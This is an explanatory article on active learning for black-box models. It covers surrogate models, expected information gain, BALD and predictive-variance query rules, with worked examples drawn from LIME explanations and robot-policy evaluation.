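# Choosing where to query a black-box model: expected information gain and predictive variance

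## What is a surrogate model, and why choose its queries carefully?

A black-box model is one that an outside investigator can study only by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without seeing its inner workings or training data. An input together with its answer is called a query. A common way to study a black-box model is to fit a much simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to its answers and examine the surrogate instead.

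Each query takes time or money, and some are more informative than others. Active learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing them. Its key idea, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), is that a learning algorithm can reach greater accuracy from fewer labelled examples if it picks the examples itself. This helps most when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are slow or expensive to get. That is usually true of a black box, because inputs are easy to generate but each label requires a query.

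### Two cases

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for explaining individual predictions. One of its examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain why the classifier put a particular post under "Atheism", LIME deletes random subsets of words from the post, sends each shortened text to the classifier, and fits a linear model to the probabilities it returns, counting the texts closest to the original most heavily. The words with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The newsgroup classifier had 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the words behind its decision included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion.

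The weights are estimates from a finite number of queries, so they can be unreliable. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) ran LIME on one record from COMPAS, a dataset of defendants' criminal histories, and got contradictory explanations from 100 queries and from 2,000. When they added uncertainty intervals to the weights, the intervals at 100 queries overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, while at 2,000 the defendant's sex stood out. So 100 random queries were too few, but 2,000 may take too long if the black box is slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, though both hardware speed and model size have increased since then.

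The other case comes from robotics. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, to map where it fails. The tasks included picking up a block and putting a block into a pot, and they scored each attempt by how far the arm got (from 0 to 6 for the pot task). They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table, and the position of a camera. After they excluded placements that the arm could not reach or where objects would overlap, 2,331 configurations remained over three tasks. One trial takes about a minute, including resetting the scene, so the full set takes about 39 hours. Liao and colleagues ran the full set so that they could compare maps built from fewer trials with a complete one. An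 evaluator with a new policy would rather run a hundred trials and use a surrogate to predict the rest.

The LIME surrogate imitates the classifier near one input, and the investigator is interested in its weights. The robot surrogate predicts a score from a configuration rather than imitating the policy, and the investigator is interested in its predictions over the whole map.

### The query loop

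Both cases fit the same procedure.

1. The investigator picks a few inputs without any help from the surrogate, usually at random, and sends them to the black box. These are the seed queries.
2. The investigator fits the surrogate to the answers.
3. A selection rule gives a score to every input in the candidate pool, the finite set of inputs from which the next queries will come. (The literature calls the selection rule an acquisition function.)
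4. The investigator queries the black box on the candidate or candidates with the best scores.
5. The investigator refits the surrogate to all the answers so far and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out or the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, use this loop to produce LIME-style explanations. They start with 10 seed queries, draw a pool of 1,000 altered inputs each round, and take 10 of them at a time, up to a total of 500. Liao and colleagues start with 30 random trials, treat every untried configuration as the pool, and add one trial per round, up to a total of 100.

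Sequential querying adds one query per round, and batch querying adds several. Sequential querying lets every choice draw on all earlier answers, whereas in a batch the investigator must choose the tenth query before seeing the answer to the first. Investigators commonly accept this for two reasons. The first is that some systems can answer queries in parallel. A neural network on modern hardware can process many inputs in nearly the time it takes for one, and a laboratory with ten robots can run ten trials at once. The second is that refitting the surrogate and rescoring the candidates also take time. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest with 5,000 queries in under three seconds on a laptop, and 5,000 rounds of refitting could easily take longer. With a single robot and a minute per trial, neither reason applies, and one query at a time is the natural choice.

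### The linear surrogate

Step 3 needs a surrogate that comes with a measure of its own uncertainty. Bayesian linear regression is the simplest that does. It models the answer y to an input z as

y = zᵀφ + ε,  with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Here z is a column of d feature values, and φ is a column of d unknown weights, which are the surrogate parameters. The product zᵀφ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. N(0, σ²) is the Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Before any query, we assume φ ~ N(0, σ²I), where I is the identity matrix, so the weights are independent and each is probably within a few σ of zero.

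Now let Z be the matrix whose rows are the inputs queried so far, and Y the column of their answers. Bayes' rule gives another Gaussian for the weights, N(φ̂, σ²V), with

V = (ZᵀZ + I)⁻¹  and  φ̂ = VZᵀY.

The posterior mean φ̂ is the current best estimate of the weights. The matrix V describes how uncertain that estimate is. Its diagonal entries, times σ², are the variances of the individual weights, and its off-diagonal entries show how errors in two weights go together. A new query at z adds one row to Z, and therefore

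new V⁻¹ = V⁻¹ + zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of z. Before any query V = I. Each query adds something to V⁻¹ and so can only reduce the uncertainty. The answer y does not appear in this update, which means that the investigator can work out what V will be after a query without making it.

Slack et al. and Chugh et al. give each input z a noise variance of σ²/π(z), where π(z) shrinks with distance from the input being explained, so that nearby inputs count more. The update then adds π(z)zzᵀ, and the formulas above are the case π(z) = 1. Both groups also treat σ² as unknown, which gives their predictions somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. Chugh et al. start from V = I in their theory but from the tighter V = I/d in their experiments.

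In the model of Slack and colleagues, ε is the mismatch between the straight-line surrogate and the curved surface of the black box. The mathematics treats this mismatch exactly like random error, even though a classifier that always returns the same probability for the same input has no randomness. More queries do not remove the mismatch. In the robot case, ε also includes real noise, such as inconsistent scoring by the operator.

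### Two sources of predictive variance

The uncertainty about the answer to a candidate z has two parts:

predictive variance = σ²zᵀVz + σ² = σ²(1 + zᵀVz).

The term σ²zᵀVz is the model variance, which comes from uncertainty in the surrogate's parameters, and σ² is the observation noise. In lecture slides on the same formula, van Hoof labels these terms "from weight uncertainty" and "from observation noise". With more data, the total variance tends to fall toward σ², but not below it.

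A surrogate with two features is enough to show this. We consider three candidates, first with V = I and then after a single query at z = (1, 1). That query changes V⁻¹ from I to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so V becomes the matrix with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3).

| Candidate z | Model variance, V = I | Predictive variance, V = I | Model variance after querying (1, 1) | Predictive variance after querying (1, 1) |
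|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | σ² | 2σ² | 0.67σ² | 1.67σ² |
| (1, 1) | 2σ² | 3σ² | 0.67σ² | 1.67σ² |
| (1, −1) | 2σ² | 3σ² | 2σ² | 3σ² |

Before any query, the surrogate is more uncertain about (1, 1) than about (1, 0), because the answer at (1, 1) depends on two unknown weights rather than one. Querying (1, 1) gives a noisy measurement of the sum of the weights. This reduces the uncertainty a good deal at (1, 1), somewhat at (1, 0), and not at all at (1, −1), where the answer depends on the difference between the weights. The observation noise has variance σ² in every row.

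### The Gaussian process surrogate

A straight line cannot fit the robot map well, because scores may be high in two corners of the table and low between them. Liao and colleagues use several surrogates, including a Gaussian process, which does not assume that the function has a particular shape. In a Gaussian process, the value f(z) at each input z is a random variable, and the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, 2006). The unknown is now the function itself rather than the weights.

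What the investigator must supply is a covariance function, or kernel, k(z, z′), which states how closely the values at two inputs go together. A common choice is exp(−½|z − z′|²/ℓ²). It is close to 1 when the inputs are much nearer to each other than the length scale ℓ, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. Given past answers Y, and taking the mean of f before any query to be zero, the chapter *Regression* in the same book derives

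posterior mean at z = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹Y

posterior variance at z = k(z, z) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c.

The column c contains the covariances between f(z) and the values at the inputs already queried, and the matrix K contains the covariances among those past values. The mean is a weighted sum of past answers. The column c tends to give more weight to answers from inputs similar to z, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight of answers that are noisy or that largely repeat one another. In the variance, k(z, z) is the uncertainty about f(z) before any query, and the term after the minus sign is how much the past queries have reduced it. Like V, this variance does not depend on the answers. It is a model variance, and adding σ² gives the predictive variance.

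For example, suppose k(z, z) = 1, σ² = 0.25, and there has been one query. At a candidate half a length scale away, the covariance is 0.88, and the variance drops from 1 to 1 − 0.88²/1.25, or about 0.38. Two length scales away, the covariance is 0.14 and the variance is still 0.985, so the query reduces uncertainty mainly at nearby points.

Bayesian linear regression is a Gaussian process with kernel σ²zᵀz′. After a query at (1, 1), the variance formula with this kernel gives the candidate (1, 0) a variance of σ² − σ⁴/(3σ²), which is the 0.67σ² in the table.

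The length scale and the noise variance are hyperparameters, settings of the surrogate that the investigator may fix in advance or learn from the answers. Everything above depends on them, because they determine how the variance splits. Rasmussen and Williams show this on data they generated with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3 and let the other settings adjust, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and the surrogate fitted every wiggle in the data as part of the function. When they fixed it at 3, the estimate rose to 0.89. The same answers can therefore fit either a rough function with little noise or a smooth function with a lot of noise.

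This is a large part of the reason for seed queries. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* describes a chicken-or-egg problem in which the best inputs depend on the hyperparameters, but learning the hyperparameters takes data. It suggests learning them first from a small set of well-spread inputs, though it warns that spreading the inputs out biases the estimate towards longer length scales. Liao and colleagues re-estimate the hyperparameters in every round, with a separate length scale for each factor, so that the fit can reflect that one factor affects the score more sharply than another. Re-estimation also means that the answers affect the variance indirectly, through the hyperparameters, which qualifies the remark that answers do not enter the variance.

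### Entropy

The table above gives the uncertainty about individual answers. To compare queries by what they teach about all the surrogate parameters together, one needs a single number for the uncertainty of a whole distribution, and the standard choice is Shannon's entropy. For a probability density p it is

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

It is large when the density is spread out and a random draw would be hard to guess, and small when the density is concentrated. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, as Gundersen (2020), in *Entropy of the Gaussian*, explains. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with covariance matrix Σ the integral has a closed form:

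H = (d/2) log(2πe) + ½ log det Σ.

In one dimension this is ½ log(2πe) plus half the logarithm of the variance. The mean does not appear, because shifting a bell curve sideways does not change its width. The square root of the determinant det Σ is proportional to the volume of the region in which the parameters probably lie. Unlike the entropy of a coin toss, the entropy of a density can be negative, and for a one-dimensional Gaussian it is negative whenever the variance is below about 0.059. This does not affect the choice of queries, which depends only on differences in entropy.

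For the linear surrogate, Σ = σ²V, so a query changes the entropy of the weights only through det V. In the two-feature example, det V is 1 before any query and 1/3 after the query at (1, 1), so the entropy falls by ½ log 3, about 0.55 nats, whatever answer the black box returns. When the fall depends on the answer, the expected information gain of the query is the average fall over the possible answers.

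## What is expected information gain, and how is it computed for one query?

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) uses Shannon's entropy to score experiments. The score depends on the experimenter's prior distribution over the unknown parameters, and Lindley meant it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) generalizes the idea to any sensible measure of uncertainty, defining the information in an experiment as the expected difference between the uncertainty before it and the uncertainty after it. With Shannon's entropy as the measure, this is Lindley's score.

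*Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992) applied the same reasoning to choosing training data for a learning algorithm. MacKay called the criterion that concerns all the parameters at once "total information gain". The more common term now is "expected information gain" (EIG), though some authors call it "mutual information".

For a candidate query z, the definition is

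EIG(z) = H[φ] − E_y( H[φ | z, y] ).

H[φ] is the entropy of the surrogate parameters given all the queries so far. H[φ | z, y] is their entropy after one more query at z that returns the answer y. E_y is the average over possible answers, each weighted by the probability the surrogate currently gives it.

### Why average over the answers?

The investigator has to choose the query z before seeing the answer y, and some answers can leave much more uncertainty than others. Suppose the surrogate's only unknown is whether the newsgroup classifier depends heavily on the word "Host", and the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. The query is a post with "Host" deleted, and the answer is whether the label changes. Suppose also that the label changes with probability 0.9 if the classifier depends heavily on the word and 0.1 if it does not, since deleting any word can occasionally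 change the label of a borderline post.

The entropy of a yes-or-no unknown is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes" and ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.1 this is 0.325 nats. Bayes' rule gives the updated p for each possible answer to the query.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Chance of dependence afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
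| Label stays the same | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.066 |

The average entropy after the query is 0.18 × 0.693 + 0.82 × 0.066 = 0.179 nats, so the expected information gain is 0.325 − 0.179 = 0.146 nats.

If the label changes, the entropy goes up, because the investigator was fairly confident before and is now at even odds. The answer is still informative, since it moves the chance of dependence from 10% to 50%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one measures the size of this move. It is 0.511 nats for a changed label and 0.066 for an unchanged one, and its average over the two answers is 0.146, the same as the average fall in entropy. The two averages are equal for every surrogate. Because the divergence is never negative, the expected information gain is never negative either, even though a particular answer can raise the entropy. The divergence also does not depend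 on how the investigator expresses the parameters, so the gain is the same whether the surrogate uses a length scale or its logarithm. For continuous parameters, entropy itself does depend on this choice.

The weights 0.18 and 0.82 come from the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate is badly wrong about the black box, the average will give too much weight to the wrong answers. MacKay thought this reliance on a correct set of hypotheses might be the main weakness of all such criteria.

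### The linear surrogate

With the linear surrogate and a known noise variance, the entropy left after a query is the same for every answer, so averaging over answers doesn't change it. The query changes the matrix V to V₊ = (V⁻¹ + zzᵀ)⁻¹.

1. The entropy of the weights is ½ ln det V plus terms that no query changes, so the gain is ½ ln(det V / det V₊).
2. The determinant of an inverse is the reciprocal of the determinant, so det V₊ = 1/det(V⁻¹ + zzᵀ). The gain is therefore ½ ln( det V × det(V⁻¹ + zzᵀ) ).
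3. The matrix determinant lemma, a standard identity, states that det(V⁻¹ + zzᵀ) = det(V⁻¹) × (1 + zᵀVz).
4. Since det V × det(V⁻¹) = 1, we are left with

EIG(z) = ½ ln(1 + zᵀVz).

To see why step 3 holds, we can factor out V⁻¹, so that V⁻¹ + zzᵀ = V⁻¹(I + Vzzᵀ). The matrix I + Vzzᵀ leaves every vector perpendicular to z unchanged, and there are d − 1 independent directions of that kind. It maps Vz to Vz + Vz(zᵀVz), which is Vz stretched by the factor 1 + zᵀVz. Since the other d − 1 directions are unchanged, the determinant of I + Vzzᵀ is this factor.

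In this example, the three candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0.9, 0.1) and c = (0, 0.8). Before any query, V = I, so zᵀVz is the squared length of the candidate z.

| Candidate | zᵀVz | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | 1 | ½ ln 2 = 0.347 |
| b = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | ½ ln 1.82 = 0.299 |
| c = (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | ½ ln 1.64 = 0.247 |

We can check the lemma on b. The matrix I + bbᵀ has rows (1.81, 0.09) and (0.09, 1.01), so its determinant is 1.81 × 1.01 − 0.09² = 1.82.

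So a is the best single query. Its gain of 0.347 nats is half a bit, meaning half of what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question that was at even odds. The reason it is not more is the noise. The quantity zᵀVz is the ratio of the model variance to the observation noise, so the formula can also be written as

EIG(z) = ½ ln(1 + model variance / observation noise).

At a, the model variance equals the noise variance. If it were nine times the noise variance, the gain would be 1.15 nats, and if it were a hundredth, the gain would be about 0.005 nats.

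MacKay's total information gain has this form. The documentation of laplax, a library that estimates the uncertainty of neural networks, gives MacKay's formula as half the logarithm of one plus a precision (the reciprocal of a variance) times the model variance. The documentation calls this precision the "prior precision", but the derivation requires the precision of the measurement, 1/σ². Its example is a small neural network with 2,209 parameters, initially trained on 11 points of a curve. Because a neural network is not linear in its parameters, the library uses a linear approximation around the fitted values, so the computed gain is also approximate.

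Explanation methods in the style of LIME add a weight π(z) to the surrogate so that nearby inputs count more. With this weight, Chugh and colleagues follow the same steps and get an expected information gain of ½ ln(1 + π(z)zᵀVz).

The other change is that σ² may be unknown. An answer far from the surrogate's prediction then raises the estimate of σ², and with it the uncertainty about every weight, so the fall in entropy depends on the answer and must be averaged over possible answers. This does not change the ranking of candidate queries. Under the surrogate, the prediction error divided by its scale has the same distribution at every candidate, so the term that depends on the answer has the same average for all of them.

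### Computing the gain from the answer instead

Most other surrogates have no determinant formula for expected information gain, and computing it directly from the definition is difficult. Parameter posteriors often have many dimensions, which usually makes their entropy intractable to compute. A grid with ten values for each of 20 weights would have 10²⁰ points, and estimating the entropy from random samples tends to introduce bias. For a Gaussian process, the unknown is a whole function with infinitely many dimensions, and the entropy in the definition is not well defined.

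Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid all this with a rearrangement. The joint entropy of the parameters and the answer, H[φ, y], can be built up in either order. One can start with the uncertainty about the parameters and add whatever uncertainty about the answer remains once they are known:

H[φ, y] = H[φ] + E_φ( H[y | z, φ] ).

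Or one can start with the answer:

H[φ, y] = H[y | z] + E_y( H[φ | z, y] ).

Setting the right-hand sides equal and moving one term from each side across gives

H[φ] − E_y( H[φ | z, y] ) = H[y | z] − E_φ( H[y | z, φ] ).

The left side is the expected information gain, and the right side contains only entropies of the answer. Both equal the mutual information between φ and y, which is symmetric, so on average learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the parameters as much as learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Foster (2022) stresses in *BALD and BED* that the two expressions are exactly equal. Any approximation comes from computing the terms.

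In the word-deletion example, the label changes with probability 0.18 overall, so the entropy of the answer is 0.471 nats. If the investigator knew whether the classifier depended on "Host", that probability would be 0.9 or 0.1, and the entropy would be 0.325 nats in either case. The difference is 0.146 nats, which matches the earlier result.

Houlsby and colleagues named this form Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. A candidate scores well if the surrogate's overall prediction is uncertain but its prediction under each parameter setting is confident, which can happen only if those predictions disagree. A candidate whose answer is 50/50 under every setting scores zero, even though the answer is uncertain.

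For the linear surrogate, the answer is Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + zᵀVz) when the weights are unknown and σ² when they are known. The expected information gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances, ½ ln(1 + zᵀVz), which matches the earlier result. With this surrogate, the entropy with known weights is the same for every candidate, so a rule called maximum entropy sampling drops that term.

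The same calculation applies to a Gaussian process, because the answer depends on the unknown function only through its value at z. The gain is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the posterior variance of f(z). In the earlier example with k(z, z) = 1 and σ² = 0.25, every candidate has a gain of 0.80 nats before any query. After one query, the gain is 0.46 nats for a candidate half a length scale from the queried point and still 0.80 for one two length scales away.

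### What the rewriting saves

Suppose there are Nx candidates and the black box could return any of Ny answers to each. To use the definition directly, an investigator has to refit the surrogate for each possible answer to each candidate and compute the entropy of the resulting posterior. That takes about Nx × Ny posterior updates. With 1,000 altered posts as candidates and a black box that returns one of ten labels, choosing a single query would take about 10,000 updates. If the answer is a real number, Ny is infinite, and the investigator has to use a sample of possible answers.

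Every term in the BALD form uses the investigator's current posterior, so one posterior is enough for the whole pool. For each candidate, the investigator only has to compute entropies over the answer, which usually has few dimensions. For a yes-or-no answer, each entropy takes one line of arithmetic once the probability is known.

This matters little for Bayesian linear regression, since ½ ln(1 + zᵀVz) already avoids refitting. It matters more for the surrogate Houlsby and colleagues used, a Gaussian process that predicts class labels, because even a single posterior has no exact formula and must be approximated. Avoiding thousands of these approximations per round makes it practical to use a slower, more accurate method for the one that remains.

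Computing E_φ( H[y | z, φ] ) still requires an average over parameters. Houlsby and colleagues found an accurate closed-form approximation for the Gaussian process classifier, but for many surrogates the investigator has to estimate the average by sampling.

### Diminishing returns

Each query adds something to V⁻¹, so zᵀVz can never rise for any candidate as the queries accumulate. A query made late therefore teaches at most what the same query would have taught earlier. For the linear surrogate one can say more precisely how fast the returns fall. Suppose that V = I before any query, and that every query has length at most 1, meaning that its squared entries sum to at most 1. Then the total gain from t queries about d weights satisfies

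total gain ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + t/d).

The proof uses only the determinant and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of V⁻¹. V_t is the matrix V after t queries.

1. The gain from query s is ½ ln(det V_{s−1} / det V_s). Adding these up from the first query to the last, every intermediate determinant cancels. Since det V₀ = 1, the total is ½ ln det(V_t⁻¹).
2. The matrix V_t⁻¹ is I plus the sum of the products zzᵀ for all the queries made. The trace of I is d, and the trace of zzᵀ is the squared length of z, which is at most 1. So the trace of V_t⁻¹ is at most d + t.
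3. The trace is also the sum of the d eigenvalues, and the determinant is their product. All of them are positive. The product of d positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most the average eigenvalue to the power d, which is at most (1 + t/d)ᵈ.
4. Taking half the logarithm gives the bound.

Chugh and colleagues use these steps to reach a slightly different result. They prove a lemma that the sum of the scores π(z)zᵀVz is at most 2d ln(1 + t/d), and they bound the gain itself within the proof.

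With two features, repeating the query a = (1, 0) t times gives information about only one weight, and the total gain is ½ ln(1 + t). Alternating between (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes the two eigenvalues equal whenever t is even, and the total gain then equals the bound.

| Number of queries | Total gain, repeating (1, 0) | Total gain, alternating (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.79 |
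| 100 | 2.31 | 3.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 6.22 |

Alternating is much better, but its gains also slow down. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Halving the uncertainty about every weight takes about four times as many queries, and each halving yields d ln 2 nats.

The bound holds for any set of queries, however the investigator chose them, so no selection rule can make the total gain grow faster than logarithmically, but a good rule can bring it closer to the bound. Suppose that random querying picks (1, 0) nine times out of ten and (0, 1) otherwise. After 100 queries in those proportions, the total gain is 3.45 nats, against 3.93 for an even split. As t grows, the gap settles at about 0.51 nats. A fixed gap in nats corresponds to a fixed ratio in the number of queries, and here random querying needs about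 5/3 times as many queries as an even split to learn the same amount. The ratio would be larger if the random inputs were more lopsided or much shorter in some directions.

The condition on length is restrictive. In LIME's explanations of images, each feature is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, so an input with all 20 patches visible has squared length 20. If the squared length can be as large as L², step 2 gives d + tL² and the bound becomes (d/2) ln(1 + tL²/d). A tighter prior lowers the bound. For d on/off features and the starting value V = I/d that Chugh and colleagues use in their experiments, the two effects cancel, and the bound is again (d/2) ln(1 + t/d). With 20 patches, the bound is 26.0 nats after 250 queries and 32.6 nats after 500.

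## When do information gain and predictive variance pick the same query?

Querying the candidate with the largest predictive variance, where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, is a simpler selection rule than maximising expected information gain. Most surrogate software already reports this variance, so the rule takes almost no extra work to apply. *Model-based Design for GPs* calls it "active learning MacKay" and presents it as the simplest sequential rule for Gaussian processes. The name suggests that the rule maximises MacKay's total information gain, and under certain conditions it does so exactly.

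### Maximum entropy sampling

In the BALD form, the expected information gain is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy it would have if the parameters were known. This second term is the entropy of the noise. If it is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest expected information gain is the one whose answer has the highest entropy.

Shewry and Wynn introduced this principle, usually called maximum entropy sampling, in 1987 for choosing where to take measurements in space. *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Sebastiani and Wynn, 2000) extended it to experiments for learning the parameters of a statistical model, including nonlinear regression models. *Notes on Maximum Entropy Design* (Wiens, 2019) sets out the technical conditions, including that the entropies of the answer and of the updated parameters are bounded.

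The condition on the noise holds whenever the answer is a function of the input plus noise from one fixed distribution. Chen, Helin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximation of differential entropy in Bayesian optimal experimental design* that the parameters then affect only the mean of the answer, and shifting a distribution does not change its entropy. The function can be nonlinear, and the noise need not be Gaussian. A yes-or-no answer is different because its randomness depends on the probability of a yes, which varies from input to input.

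For example, suppose an investigator has narrowed a robot's score as a function of table height down to two equally likely curves, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². At a height where the curves are Δ apart, the answer's distribution is an equal mixture of two bell curves with centres Δ apart. Its entropy rises with Δ, so the best height is the one where the curves differ most. Sebastiani and Wynn prove that with two candidate parameter values and Gaussian noise, an optimal plan can make every query at a single input.

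The variance of this answer is σ² + Δ²/4, which also rises with Δ, so the variance rule picks the same height.

### From entropy to variance

The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance and rises with it, whereas for most distributions the variance does not determine the entropy. If the answer is Gaussian and the noise variance is σ² everywhere, the expected information gain is ½ ln(1 + model variance / σ²), as derived earlier. The predictive variance, the model variance and the gain therefore rank the candidates in the same order.

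With the linear surrogate, the candidates (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8) have predictive variances of 2σ², 1.82σ² and 1.64σ² before any query, and their information gains rank them in the same order. The two criteria also pick the same query in the earlier example of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters. After one query, the candidate two length scales away has the larger predictive variance (1.24, against 0.63 for the nearer candidate) and the larger gain.

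The agreement is guaranteed if five conditions hold.

1. Each query returns one number. The rocket simulator that Gramacy and Lee (2008), in *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments*, studied returns six, including lift and drag. The entropy of six Gaussian answers depends on the determinant of their covariance matrix, and no single variance determines that.
2. The surrogate's posterior is Gaussian, so its prediction of the answer is too.
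3. The noise variance is the same for every candidate. LIME-style surrogates that give distant inputs more noise break this condition.
4. The hyperparameters are fixed while the investigator scores the pool. Re-estimating them between rounds does no harm, because both rules use the same estimates within a round. If the surrogate instead averages over several plausible settings, its prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, and the variance no longer determines the entropy.
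5. The investigator chooses one query at a time. Ramazyan and Derkach (2026), in *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation*, describe the most informative set of queries as the variance-maximising design, but for a set the quantity to maximise is a determinant that accounts for overlap.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-curve example the answer is not Gaussian, and the rules still agree.

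The two rules can also agree on a poor query. Gramacy and Lee wanted to map the lift of a planned NASA booster, using a simulator that took 5 to 20 hours per run. The lift has a sharp ridge near the speed of sound. In a standard Gaussian process, the variance at an input does not depend directly on the answers nearby, so neither rule would send extra queries to the ridge. They dealt with this by changing the surrogate, dividing the input space into regions and fitting a separate Gaussian process in each.

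*Model-based Design for GPs* describes another shared failure. With only 12 seed queries, the fit sometimes treats nearly all the variation as noise and settles on a long length scale. The predictive variance is then highest at the edges of the input space, so the next queries go there. In that example the true function is almost zero there, so the answers reinforce the bad fit.

### The same ranking but different sizes

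Taking the logarithm keeps the candidates in the same order but changes the distances between them. The supplemental material for *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* derives the agreement for Gaussian processes, but it describes the entropy of a Gaussian as proportional to its variance, when entropy actually increases with the logarithm of the variance. The table shows how the gain changes when the model variance doubles.

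| Model variance | Gain (nats) | Gain if the model variance doubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ² | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| σ² | 0.347 | 0.549 | 58% |
| 9σ² | 1.151 | 1.472 | 28% |
| 100σ² | 2.308 | 2.652 | 15% |

When the model variance is small compared with the noise, the information gain is nearly proportional to the variance. When the variance is large compared with the noise, each doubling of it adds about 0.35 nats to the gain.

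In the two-curve example, the gain cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because a query can only help decide between two equally likely possibilities. When the curves are 2σ apart, the variance is 2σ² and the gain is 0.34 nats. When they are 10σ apart, the variance rises to 26σ², but the gain is only 0.69 nats.

This matters when queries take different amounts of time. Suppose moving a block and running a trial takes one minute, while changing the height of the table and running a trial takes three. The first trial has a model variance of σ² and the second has 4σ². Per minute, the second trial has more model variance (1.33σ² against σ²), but the first gives more information (0.35 nats against 0.27). Information gain is the better measure here because the gains from successive queries add up to the total fall in entropy, whereas variances do not.

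### When the noise variance is unknown

The third condition requires constant noise variance, but an investigator seldom knows its value. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) says that an unknown noise variance generally changes the criteria for a good design. For the linear surrogate with the usual prior, however, not knowing the variance leaves the ranking of queries unchanged, as a short derivation shows.

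The usual prior is conjugate, so the distribution keeps its form after every answer. Under this prior, 1/σ² has a gamma distribution and, given σ², the weights have the distribution N(φ̂, σ²V). The expected information gain about the weights and σ² together follows in four steps.

1. For a given σ², the answer at z is Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + zᵀVz).
2. Averaging over σ² turns this into a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. Its scale is s√(1 + zᵀVz), where s² is the current estimate of σ², and its tails depend on a number ν, the degrees of freedom, which rises by one with each answer. Neither s nor ν depends on z.
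3. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant adds the logarithm of that constant to its entropy. The entropy of the answer is therefore ½ ln(1 + zᵀVz) plus terms that do not depend on z.
4. Once the weights and σ² are known, only the Gaussian noise remains. Its entropy, averaged over σ², is also the same for every z.

Subtracting the last entropy from the one before it gives

EIG(z) = ½ ln(1 + zᵀVz) + C(ν),

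where C(ν) is roughly 1/(2ν). At ν = 10 it is 0.051 nats, so the gain at (1, 0) with V = I rises from 0.347 to 0.397 nats, and every other candidate's gain rises by the same amount. The constant is the gain from an input whose features are all zero. The answer to such a query is pure noise, and all it can teach is how noisy the answers are.

When ν is above 2, the variance of the Student-t answer is s²(1 + zᵀVz)ν/(ν − 2), so the variance rule ranks the candidates in the same order. The result depends on the prior. In the conjugate prior, the spread of the weights scales with σ. If the investigator instead fixes that spread independently of σ, V depends on σ² after the first query, and step 3 fails.

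### Uncertainty about parameters and about predictions

An older theorem links the two kinds of uncertainty for whole sets of queries. A design assigns each input z a share w(z) of the queries, and the shares add to 1. Let M be the sum of w(z)zzᵀ over all inputs. After t queries with no prior, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is σ²M⁻¹/t, and the variance of the surrogate's prediction at z is (σ²/t)zᵀM⁻¹z.

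A D-optimal design maximises det M, which minimises the size of the region that probably contains the weights. *Optimal experimental design* notes that rescaling the weights does not change which design is D-optimal, though it can change the optimal design under some other criteria. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, and exactly when the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z equals d, the number of weights. In the version given in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the features must be linearly independent and the set of possible feature vectors must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.

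The proof is short.

1. The average of zᵀM⁻¹z over the design, with each input weighted by its share, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d. The largest value is therefore at least d for every design.
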